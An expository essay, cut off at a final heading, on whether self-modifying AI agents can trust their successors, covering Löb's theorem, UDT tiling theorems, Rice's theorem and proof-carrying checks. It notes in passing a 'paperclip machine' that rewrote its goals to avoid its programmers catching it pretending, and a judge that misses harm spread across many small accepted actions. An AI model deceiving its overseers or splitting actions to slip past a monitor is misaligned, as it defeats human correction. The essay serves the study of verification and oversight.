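The new axioms don't commit the system to anything false about arithmetic. When κ is 0, they are trivially true because their condition fails. If the system is true when κ is n, then everything it proves is true for that n, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1. By induction, they are true for every value of κ. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the line of successors is safe for any number of steps, but an agent inside it can't, because as far as it can tell, κ may be small and the guarantee may run out soon. It is also unclear what κ would mean to a real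 agent, or what believing such axioms would involve.

These constructions also need a suitable environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their surroundings. He shows that this is possible in a particular kind of causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. A river system with unknown weather and rival users would be much harder to describe this way.

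### Changing what the agent has to prove

Another way around the obstacle is to let the agent act on a weaker proof. If a proof of A would allow it to open a sluice, its designers could also accept a proof that A is provable. Weaver points out that this deals with both the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write out. *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 forum post, describes a similar idea, in which a program proves that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. The post says that the idea is not new and will probably be brittle.

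Weaver shows that the simple rule still leaves gaps. The agent might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either part separately, even though either would justify opening the sluice. Designers can't fix this by telling the agent to ignore references to provability. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

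Weaver proposes adding a new term, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. It also doesn't assume that every statement is either assertible or not assertible. Weaver proves that, with these restrictions, the system can show that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its consistency is assertible. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the system still can't infer A from "A is provable".

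The agent's rule for acting supplies the missing step by letting the agent treat a proof that A is assertible as permission for any action that A would permit. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. The rule is therefore safe for decisions that depend on arithmetic, even though the agent has no proof that assertible statements are true.

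This works well for an assistant that only reports theorems. Weaver suggests that a self-modifying machine could stay within this easier case by limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite. Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder, because its maker has to approve all its future judgements at once. For this case Weaver introduces an endless series of constants in which each is one greater than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't form such a series, because they would eventually reach zero. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks it unlikely that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

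Ahrenbach (2024) argues in a draft, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The proposed logics block Löb's proof by dropping one of the proof's premises, positive introspection, which says that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. In one of these logics, an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim.

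This is a reasonable description of human belief, since people do misjudge what they know, but it doesn't describe an agent that relies on proofs in PA. Such an agent can check any proof it finds and thereby prove that the proof exists, so provability satisfies positive introspection whether or not the agent's designers want it to.

Ahrenbach's logics also keep the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. These are enough to produce the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The paradox uses the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it. But this conclusion is the sentence itself, so the sentence is a theorem and the agent does know it. Dropping positive introspection blocks Löb's proof, but the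 paradox doesn't use that premise, so dropping it doesn't make these logics of knowledge safe for an agent that can reason about such sentences.

### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 technical note, shows that consistency is not enough for a mind that acts on its proofs. An agent with an endless future has to press a button at least once, on any day. Each day, if it can prove that it will press the button on some later day, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise, it presses the button. Suppose that each day it also assumes that whatever it proves the next day will be true.

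On Monday the agent considers what will happen on Tuesday. If it presses the button then, the task is done. If it doesn't, that will be because it has proved on Tuesday that it will press the button later, and on Monday it assumes that Tuesday's proofs are true. It concludes that it will press the button after Monday in either case, so it doesn't press it on Monday. It reasons the same way on every later day, so it never presses the button, although every day it has a proof that it will.

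A deadline would remove the problem, because on the last day the agent could not prove that it would press the button later. If there is no deadline, the claim that it will press the button on some later day is false, but no finite number of days without a press can disprove it.

The repaired sequence of systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* allows this mistake. Suppose the agent uses T₀ on Monday, T₁ on Tuesday and so on. Each day it can check the condition about ZF for that day's number, find that it holds, and accept the next day's proofs. It can therefore put off pressing the button for ever, even though all the systems are consistent.

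An agent with a sound system would eventually press the button under the same rule. If it ever put off pressing the button, it would have a proof that it would press it later, and the proof would be correct. Fallenstein's system is sound in its claims about ordinary arithmetic, so it would avoid the mistake if the problem were stated in ordinary arithmetic. But to stay sound, it has to treat every guarantee as one that might expire.

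Fallenstein and Soares presented the two problems together in 2014. In their model, a naive agent either couldn't justify obviously safe rewrites or could put off an important task forever. They argued that the difficulty extends beyond their formalism. A designer who responds to the Löbian obstacle by making a mind more willing to accept its own future conclusions therefore has to check that those conclusions will be true, which a proof of consistency alone can't show.

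### Whether real minds face this obstacle

In their 2015 paper on reasoning about smarter successors, Fallenstein and Soares accepted that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proof. They still considered proof-based agents the best formal model then available, and hoped that studying them would lead to insights for more realistic designs. They thought the obstacle exposed a gap in our understanding of reliable reasoning. People accept conclusions they reached years ago without repeating the work, and mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Such trust seems reasonable, but a proof-based agent can't justify it in general, even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the other reasoner's code.

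Demski has since written that he has lost interest in the logical approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that probabilistic solutions look less suspicious than logical ones. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

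Demski also objects to trying to prove that every action is safe. He would rather prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties, show that these persist through self-modification under reasonable assumptions, and examine what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. He still expects reasoning based on Löb's theorem to be useful for cooperation between agents.

Designers might avoid much of the problem by fixing the learning algorithm permanently and letting the system improve only within it. Demski doubts that this would be enough if the designers don't understand what the algorithm produces. The algorithm might produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement, and keeping it fixed might not stop them from acting on those views.

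Demski's objection to the logical approach seems right for the old water program. No realistic axioms about rainfall would let the program prove that opening a sluice will keep the city supplied. At best it could prove that a shortage was unlikely under some weather model, so a rule that required proof of success would stop it from doing anything. The Löbian obstacle would still matter if the program kept a small proof checker to approve changes to its code. The checker could approve a new pump controller, but if someone proposed replacing the checker with another that used the same axioms, the old checker could not prove in general that whatever the new one approved would be safe.

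## Trust based on expected value instead of proof

The old water program can't prove that opening a sluice will keep the city supplied, but it can estimate how likely that is and choose by expected utility. It can then approve a successor if it expects a better score with the successor than without it, even if it can't prove that all the successor's actions will succeed. But the program still has to rely on judgements it hasn't made yet, so the Löbian obstacle might return in another form.

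Stuart Armstrong examined this in a 2013 forum post, *Probabilistic Löb theorem*. Löb's theorem can be translated into probabilities by replacing "P is provable" with "the agent gives P a probability of at least 99 per cent". Under the translated theorem, an agent could be certain that "if I give P at least 99 per cent, then P is true" only if it were already certain of P.

The usual proof fails under this translation. One of its steps combines the agent's belief in a sentence with its belief that it holds that belief. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of each, together they guarantee only 98 per cent confidence in the conclusion. The premise applies only to claims held with at least 99 per cent confidence, so the proof can't continue.

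The translated theorem is also false for an agent that knows its own probabilities well. Let P be 0 = 1. The agent gives P a probability of zero and is certain that it gives P less than 99 per cent. It is therefore certain of "if I give 0 = 1 at least 99 per cent, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false, but it doesn't believe 0 = 1. A consistent proof system can't do the same, because it can't prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

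However, no agent can know its own probabilities exactly. Consider the sentence "the agent gives this sentence less than 30 per cent". At 29 per cent the sentence is true, and at 30 per cent it is false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can avoid the contradiction if it knows its probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error. It then gives the sentence almost exactly 30 per cent and isn't sure whether that probability is above or below 30. A commenter below *Probabilistic Löb theorem* points out that any such set of probabilities must violate the translated theorem.

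But the forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warns that this result doesn't resolve the Löbian obstacle. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them, and nobody had yet worked through how a self-modifying agent would use them.

### Beliefs about other minds' computations

An agent that relies on a successor needs beliefs about what the successor's program will do. The standard models of ideal learning don't allow for this. Solomonoff induction predicts data by weighing every computer program that might have produced it, and AIXI is an agent that chooses its actions using such predictions. Neither is computable, so neither is among the programs it considers. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls it a fundamental flaw that the environments in these models can't contain other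 equally powerful systems.

A reflective oracle repairs the models. An agent can ask it whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some number, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. For example, a program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

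Agents with such an oracle can reason about each other as equals. The forum post *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* reports later work with Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor on games between such agents. The grain of truth problem is whether players who are all learning at once can start with beliefs that include each other's real strategies.

The oracle doesn't help with Vinge's principle, though. If the old water program had one, it could find out how its successor would act in each possible drought, or at least the probability of each action, so it would never need to trust the successor on more general grounds. A real program has to form beliefs about computations that it lacks the resources to run.

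Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities over time. For example, the definition of π settles whether its 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, but nobody can compute that digit. Until somebody does, 10 per cent is a sensible probability that it is a 7.

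The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. If they are betting on a digit that only the bookmaker has computed, the bookmaker can win money from a reasonable bettor. Logical induction therefore uses a weaker standard. It treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no easily computed betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

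Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner of this kind comes to trust its later beliefs. If it learns only that next year it will give some claim a probability of at least 90 per cent, it should already give the claim roughly 90 per cent or more. This result holds in the long run, but the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The result covers only beliefs, and a mind can fully trust its later beliefs while wanting to change its later decisions.

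### Updateless decision theory

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how this can happen. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

Before the flip, being the kind of agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that decides by its latest beliefs will then refuse, which is the correct choice under both standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. Its beliefs are correct and its goals haven't changed, but before the flip it would have paid up to $45 to rewrite its later self to pay.

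The same weakness affects agreements. Suppose the upstream water program threatens to close a sluice if its neighbour breaks their agreement, and closing it would harm both cities. If the neighbour breaks the agreement anyway, carrying out the threat would harm the program's own city and gain it nothing, so a program that follows either standard theory won't do it. A neighbour that knows this has little reason to take the threat seriously.

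Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observation, so it pays Omega the $10. It should not need to bind its later self, because that self will already act as the earlier one would have wanted.

In Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one action at a time. Let o be what it observes and π the table that represents its policy. It chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

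E[U | π(o) = a],

using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. It treats its other entries in the table as uncertain facts about the world.

Demski and colleagues use an example with two buttons to show how this can go wrong. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second round and asks it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

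Let r be the probability that the agent gives to pressing red on the other occasion. Pressing red is then worth 5r dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so UDT 1.0 presses red when

5r > 10(1 − r), which means r > 2/3.

If r is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. The agent presses red both times and collects $5, which confirms its pessimism about itself. Both presses serve the same goal, so the problem lies entirely in what the agent expects of itself. If it could, it would press green first and rewire itself to press green again, which would guarantee $10.

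Telling the agent which press it is on creates the problem. If the two occasions looked identical, one entry in the table would decide both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green. In 2010 Dai offered a more general solution, UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole table at once. The all-green table is worth $10, the all-red table $5, and the two mixed tables nothing, so UDT 1.1 always presses green.

### An agent that chooses everything at once

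Demski and colleagues prove a simple tiling theorem for UDT 1.1. Its one assumption is that the environment is fair, meaning that an agent's score depends only on its outward behaviour. Penalising an agent for walking east would be fair, since it could walk another way, but penalising it for being written in C++ instead of Python would not. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise reward agents for rewriting themselves.

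An agent can pretend to rewire itself and later do what the rewiring would have made it do. In a fair environment, pretending and actually rewiring get the same score, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers self-modification. The fairness assumption excludes the case of the paperclip machine, which rewrote its goals because its programmers would have caught it pretending.

However, the theorem involves no real trust, because every decision comes from a single calculation and none has to rely on another. To use UDT 1.1, the water program would have to choose its response to every possible history of rainfall before the first rain. UDT 1.0 is closer to how a limited mind has to work, because it makes each decision only when the situation comes up.

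But UDT 1.0 can fall into traps like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues first exclude these by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good by itself. Together with fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They are dissatisfied with this theorem too, since the agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it thinks well of its own decisions.

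### An agent that trusts its later choices

Their main theorem, the third in the paper, makes the agent reason about how its later self decides. It rests on five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modifying action changes exactly one other decision, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so, given that one will make the same later choice anyway.
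- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Suppose the agent works out the best combination of a present action and a later one. If it knows only that its later action will be the one in that combination, and not what the action is, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew.
- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action in the best combination is also the one that looks best when it considers the later decision separately.
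- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will decide by UDT 1.0, although it may not know what it will decide.

A small example shows how these fit together. In spring the water program can store or release water, and in summer it can ration water or not. It scores the results as follows.

| | Ration in summer | Don't ration |
|---|---|---|
| Store in spring | 90 | 70 |
| Release in spring | 60 | 50 |

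The program can also store the water and rewire itself so that it has to ration in summer. Call this action m, and let m̂ be the pretended version, in which the program stores the water but only appears to rewire itself. E(a) is the expected score of a spring action a, and E(a, b) is the expected score of a followed by a summer action b. In the chain below, a ranges over the spring actions that don't modify the program.

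1. E(m) = E(m̂, ration). By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then rationing, which is 90. Limited Self-Modification ensures that only one later choice has to appear here.
2. E(m̂, ration) ≤ max E(a, ration). Pretending is one of the ordinary spring actions, so it can't beat the best of them.
3. max E(a, ration) ≤ max E(a, b). Letting the summer action vary as well can't lower the maximum. The best combination is to store and then ration, still worth 90.
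4. max E(a, b) ≤ max E(a, the summer action in the best combination). This is Faith in Joint Argmax. The program now has only a description of its summer action, but it still expects at least 90.
5. The summer action in the best combination is also the one that looks best separately, by Action Coordination. The program can therefore replace the first description with the second, and the value stays the same.
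6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the program is already certain that it will take the summer action that looks best separately. The description adds nothing, so the program can drop it, which leaves max E(a).

Putting the steps together gives

E(m) ≤ max E(a).

Storing the water without rewiring is worth at least 90, so the program has no reason to force its later choice. In a table this small, the program can easily predict that it will ration, but the argument would work equally well if the summer decision were too complicated to predict. In this respect the theorem follows Vinge's principle.

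Action Coordination fails in the two-button case. To an agent with r above 2/3, red looks best for the second press considered separately, but the best combination is green for both presses. The fifth step is therefore invalid, and the agent does want to rewire itself.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference. In the example, rewiring and not rewiring are both worth 90, so the program could do either. Rewiring is harmless as long as the program's beliefs are accurate, because the rewired program would act the same way. But the five assumptions mostly describe what the agent believes about itself, so an agent that is wrong about its own later decisions can still satisfy them.

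The agent's decisions also share one utility function and one set of prior probabilities, which is reasonable for a later moment of the same agent. But a program considering a new design would first have to establish that the design uses the program's utility function and follows UDT 1.0, and the theorem gives no method for doing this.

### The cost of the assumptions

Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as rather strong. The agent's estimate of how good its later action will be has to be as high as if it knew the action, though it doesn't have to know it. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle.

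A chess program can decide to think for another minute without proof that the extra time will improve its move. It needs to expect an improvement, but it doesn't need to know how large. Yudkowsky observes that this decision already involves reasoning about thoughts the program hasn't had yet.

The stronger requirement matters in the water example. Suppose the program finds its summer decision hard to foresee and expects only 84 from storing water and deciding in summer. It still values rewiring itself to ration at 90, because that is a definite plan, so it rewires. A limited mind may often be in this position, because it can evaluate a definite plan more easily than the results of thinking it hasn't done yet.

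The Limited Self-Modification assumption is just as unrealistic, since a program that edits its rainfall model changes its decisions in every future drought. Demski and colleagues think they can relax the assumption considerably, though perhaps not completely for agents that learn. An agent can judge a change by its results only if it sees them within a finite time, but the effects of a permanent change never end.

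The model also assumes that every modification works. Real edits can fail halfway or have unintended effects, and ordinary actions can damage the mind that takes them. For example, the water program might flood its own computers if it opens a sluice above its control building.

Demski's later paper *Communication & Trust*, for the 2025 ILIAD conference, drops the model's separate class of self-modifying actions with known effects. The agent now treats every action as having some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. In his writing notes (abramdemski, 2025), he traces the paper to Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of a UDT agent could communicate. His first informal proof was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times.

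The two-button case suggests why communication might help. Suppose the agent can leave itself a truthful note after the first press. If the note records a green press, the second instance presses green too, because green then earns $10 and red earns nothing. The first instance can work this out and confidently press green without rewiring anything.

### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed web manuscript from 2026, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. It lets the agent underestimate its later choice by some amount ε and follows the error through the proof. The error passes to the conclusion without growing:

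E(m) ≤ max E(a) + ε.

In the water example, the program expected 84 when it should have expected 90, so ε is 6 and rewiring can look better by at most 6 points.

The manuscript then argues that learning makes ε tend to zero on average. Its argument uses a type of agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. The agent faces similar decisions over many rounds and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. It stops relying on hypotheses that repeatedly promise more than it receives. Under the manuscript's conditions, the total error divided by the number of rounds tends to zero, and so do the errors from the steps that use Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

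An average of this kind allows the agent to keep making mistakes forever. Suppose it wrongly prefers to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. It makes only seven such mistakes in its first million rounds, and its average error tends to zero. That would be an excellent record for ordinary decisions, but a single bad rewrite may be permanent, and the theorem may no longer cover the resulting agent.

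The result needs further conditions. One version assumes branch independence, meaning that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. Suppose the water program believes that it will ration in summer only if it released water in spring. It then expects a score of 60 if it learns that it will ration and 70 if it learns that it won't. If it considers the summer choice separately, not rationing looks better, even though rationing gives the higher score whether or not it released water in spring. The manuscript has a numerical example with the same structure.

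It offers two ways to do without this assumption. In one, the action the agent takes now must be the best response to every possible later choice. Storing water meets this condition because it scores higher than releasing water, whether or not the program rations. The agent can check the condition from its own estimates, but it may settle on a policy worse than the best one available.

The other way is for the agent to commit itself to exploring. It tries every combination of present and later choices infinitely often, but in an ever smaller share of rounds. It doesn't have to try any permanent rewrite, because under Fine-Grained Fairness it can learn the value of a rewrite by pretending to make it and then choosing as the rewritten agent would. Exploring this way requires a long series of decisions in which each combination keeps the same average reward. Managing a river under a changing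 climate wouldn't meet that condition, and if the options included emptying the reservoirs, the program would have to empty them again and again.

The manuscript's abstract describes the exploring version as removing omniscience, but each modification in that version still changes only one decision. The proof also relies on the agent and its successor sharing a system of estimates, and the manuscript lists a successor with its own estimates as an open problem. That problem would arise for the old water program with any successor that learned about the river for itself.

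### Which beliefs the agent should start from

A limited mind also has trouble with the prior probabilities that UDT relies on. An agent that uses logical induction may start with nearly arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, because it hasn't had time to think. If it always did what it would have wanted to commit to at that point, those beliefs would lead it to some very bad decisions.

Demski and colleagues use a variation on counterfactual mugging to illustrate the behaviour they would like instead. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips before the real one. Suppose Omega bases its prediction only on whether the agent would pay after seeing those same flips. The agent should then use the evidence and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, that probability is 11/12, so the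 agent should refuse.

Now suppose Omega averages over all the practice flips that the agent might have seen. The agent should pay regardless of which flips it saw, because heads and tails are equally likely across all the possible biases. UDT therefore already takes evidence into account exactly when Omega's prediction depends on it. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat mathematical discoveries the same way, so that it acts on what it later works out unless it has a good reason not to.

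Nobody knows how to achieve this yet. It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. One option is to treat all of the agent's current beliefs together as the observation. But a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many claims at any time, and a description of all those probabilities is far too long to be on the list. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for beliefs about such long claims, which make each change of mind look like an ordinary response to evidence. The rules still allow an agent to be certain that its beliefs will never change, even though those beliefs do change. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier built a version of UDT for logical induction, but it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

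In *Coherent Care*, Demski concedes that needing a prior is a real drawback of UDT. Advising an agent with the standard theories requires only its current beliefs, while UDT also requires the beliefs it started with, including which mathematical truths it already knew. He thinks the drawback is minor for agents that come with a prior anyway, as AIXI does. It seems serious to him when people and AI systems describe the world in different concepts, a case he wants a theory of trust to cover.

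### Estimators that trust themselves

Christiano and co-authors have suggested another route, a heuristic estimator that would take a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it and return a best guess. Mathematicians already reason this way when they treat the primality of each number as partly a matter of chance to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two. A new argument can raise or lower the estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else anyone learns.

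Such an estimator might be able to trust itself in a way that a proof system can't. Let G(Y) be its estimate of a quantity Y from the arguments it has. A natural condition for self-trust is

G(Y − G(Y)) = 0,

which means that the estimator doesn't expect to be wrong in either direction. If it expected its estimate to be 5 too low, it should already have added 5. The condition concerns expected error and doesn't require any particular estimate to be right, so it asks for much less than soundness. An agent of this kind could accept a later estimate without repeating the work. The idea remains a proposal, because Christiano and his co-authors have no general algorithm that behaves as they think a heuristic estimator should.

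## What a weaker mind can check about a stronger one from its code

Suppose the old water program has the complete code of a more capable mind, either its own successor or the program downstream, and that mind really runs this code. A peer would still have to show that it does. Simulating the mind in every possible drought would take too long, but reading its code might not. Similarly, a person can see from a thermostat's design that it will switch the heating off at 30 degrees, without testing it in every kind of weather.

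### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs, so the theorem covers properties such as never flooding the town. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

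The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

Now take any program X and build a water controller around it. On day n, the controller does the following:

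1. It runs X from the beginning for n steps.
2. If X hasn't stopped by then, it operates the sluices properly.
3. If X has stopped, it opens every sluice and floods the town.

The controller is safe if and only if X never stops. A procedure that could recognise every safe controller would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists, even for a checker that can read every line of X. If X searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, for example, the checker can't certify the controller without proving the conjecture. Running the controller for a million days would show only that X doesn't stop within a million steps.

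But the theorem applies only to procedures that must give a correct verdict on every program. A checker that sometimes answers "I don't know" can still prove many programs safe. Suppose the last step of a program stops the sluice from opening more than 40 per cent. A short proof then shows that the sluice never opens further, whatever the rest of the program computes, even if the rest is far more intelligent than the checker. Such a checker will reject some safe programs because it can't prove them safe. A mind designing a successor may be able to accept this, because it needs only one good design that it can prove safe.

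### Whether generality rules out lasting safety

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. It represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The rule must meet three conditions. Its effect must depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. It must make at least one safe program unsafe. Finally, a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and the rule must keep it unsafe.

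Gumbau Mezquita proves that under these conditions no procedure can decide, for every x, whether

x is safe ⟺ Φ(x) is safe.

This property depends only on the behaviour of x and holds for some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies to it directly. The preprint concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

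This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. A rule that replaces every program with one that floods the town meets all three conditions, yet anyone who knows that x is safe can predict that Φ(x) won't be. The theorem holds for this rule only because it's hard to tell whether x was safe. For other rules, the question is hard even when x is known to be safe. For example, a rule might put the program in charge of a second reservoir and so activate code that had never affected anything. The checker would then have to judge that code, which could be arbitrary.

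A result about all programs also doesn't settle what a checker can prove about a particular one. Suppose a water program adds the latest year of rainfall to its forecasts every year and keeps the 40 per cent limit on its sluice. It may go on making new decisions forever, but a simple induction proves that the sluice never opens past the limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes can escape the theorem, but it would lose some ability to improve itself. Lasting certification therefore conflicts with unrestricted self-modification, which Gumbau Mezquita treats as part of being general. The preprint doesn't measure how much ability a restricted system would lose, and a mind might be very capable even if it couldn't turn itself into every possible program.

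*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theorem and recommends building AI systems from verified parts. Designers would first prove a finite set of models and operations aligned, then combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all aligned by construction.

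The proposal makes two large assumptions: that somebody has already written a judge, a program J(i, o) that computes whether output o is acceptable for input i, and that the system always halts. If both hold and inputs are L bits long, a checker can run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and use the judge to test every output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually impractical. A water controller with ten sensors, each giving a 16-bit reading, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸.

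They suggest a less demanding method, which is to run the judge while the system is working. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a fallback output that the judge accepts. This requires an acceptable fallback for every input, and there may not be one in a flood, when it can be dangerous either to open a sluice or to leave it shut. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so a program that controls a reservoir could empty it through many small releases, each of which the judge would accept.

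Melo and colleagues recognise that repeated action can break the guarantee. They would therefore require the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, and they compare this limit to mortality. A counter could enforce it. Alternatively, the agent could have a utility function of the form

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward.

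The limit must cover the agent's whole lifetime. The controller built around X finishes its calculation every day, but no procedure can recognise all the safe controllers of this kind, because they run forever. If the controller had to shut down after 10,000 days, a checker could work through every day. But the city would then need another controller, and the old one would again have to judge a successor.

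Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a checker can in principle determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but no procedure can do this for all the finite systems that a self-modifying mind might become. Even one finite system can be too large to check. Chess, for example, has around 10⁴⁴ positions. Melo and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that a decidable question may still be impractical to answer and that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

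The theorems in the two papers are compatible. Gumbau Mezquita considers a checker that has to judge whatever program it meets, while Melo and colleagues consider a designer who can choose a program that is easy to judge. The old water program is in the designer's position when it builds a successor, but in the checker's when it meets a peer, unless the peer had some reason to make itself easy to check.

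### Minds built to be checked

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, which requires a program's supplier to prove that the program is safe. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of the computer's memory. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it follows the policy. The user's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, so a supplier can't substitute a proof of something easier. The computer then checks the proof line by line.

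Checking the proof takes very little ingenuity, even when finding it takes a great deal. The user doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how it found the proof. If somebody alters the program on the way, the user rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program still follows the policy.

Gumbau Mezquita's preprint also argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The preprint models a weaker supervisor as one that sees a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and it proves that a changing system can pass every such test while misbehaving elsewhere. This limits what testing can establish, but a proof checker reads the code, and one proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The checker can be a small, fixed program even when the mind that wrote the proof is vastly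 more capable.

Gumbau Mezquita identifies two drawbacks of requiring a mind to supply proofs. The mind must give up safe actions whose proofs are too long for the checker, and it must pause after each change so that it never acts in a form nobody has certified.

Amin applies the same idea to self-modification. A proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a change and supplies a proof. A small trusted program called the gate checks the proof and decides whether to admit the change. Only the gate has to be reliable, so the proposer can be far too intelligent for anyone to audit.

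Amin has built an example in which programs can rewrite the rules of the language they run in. A gate admits a change only with a valid proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that every expression that already had a value keeps it. One change lets numbers be applied as functions, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24. The gate admits it because existing expressions such as 1 + 2 keep their values. The gate rejects another change, which would double every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would then give 6 and so no valid proof exists.

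The system can also change a gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up. This resembles the old water program's proof checker having to approve its own replacement, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of such towers and which kinds of system and gate can't work together.

The policy in the example is easy to state because it preserves old behaviour exactly. It would be too strict for the old water program, whose successor is supposed to make better decisions in droughts that the old program already handles. A conservative extension would forbid any change to those decisions. A policy that allowed improvements would have to define "better" precisely enough for a proof.

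Engineers are now applying proof-carrying methods to language models, but to prove much narrower claims. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a certificate about embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. The certificate is sound only when a certain inequality holds. In the paper's tests, the inequality held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries, so the guarantee was missing most often for inputs meant to cause trouble.

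### Questioning a stronger mind

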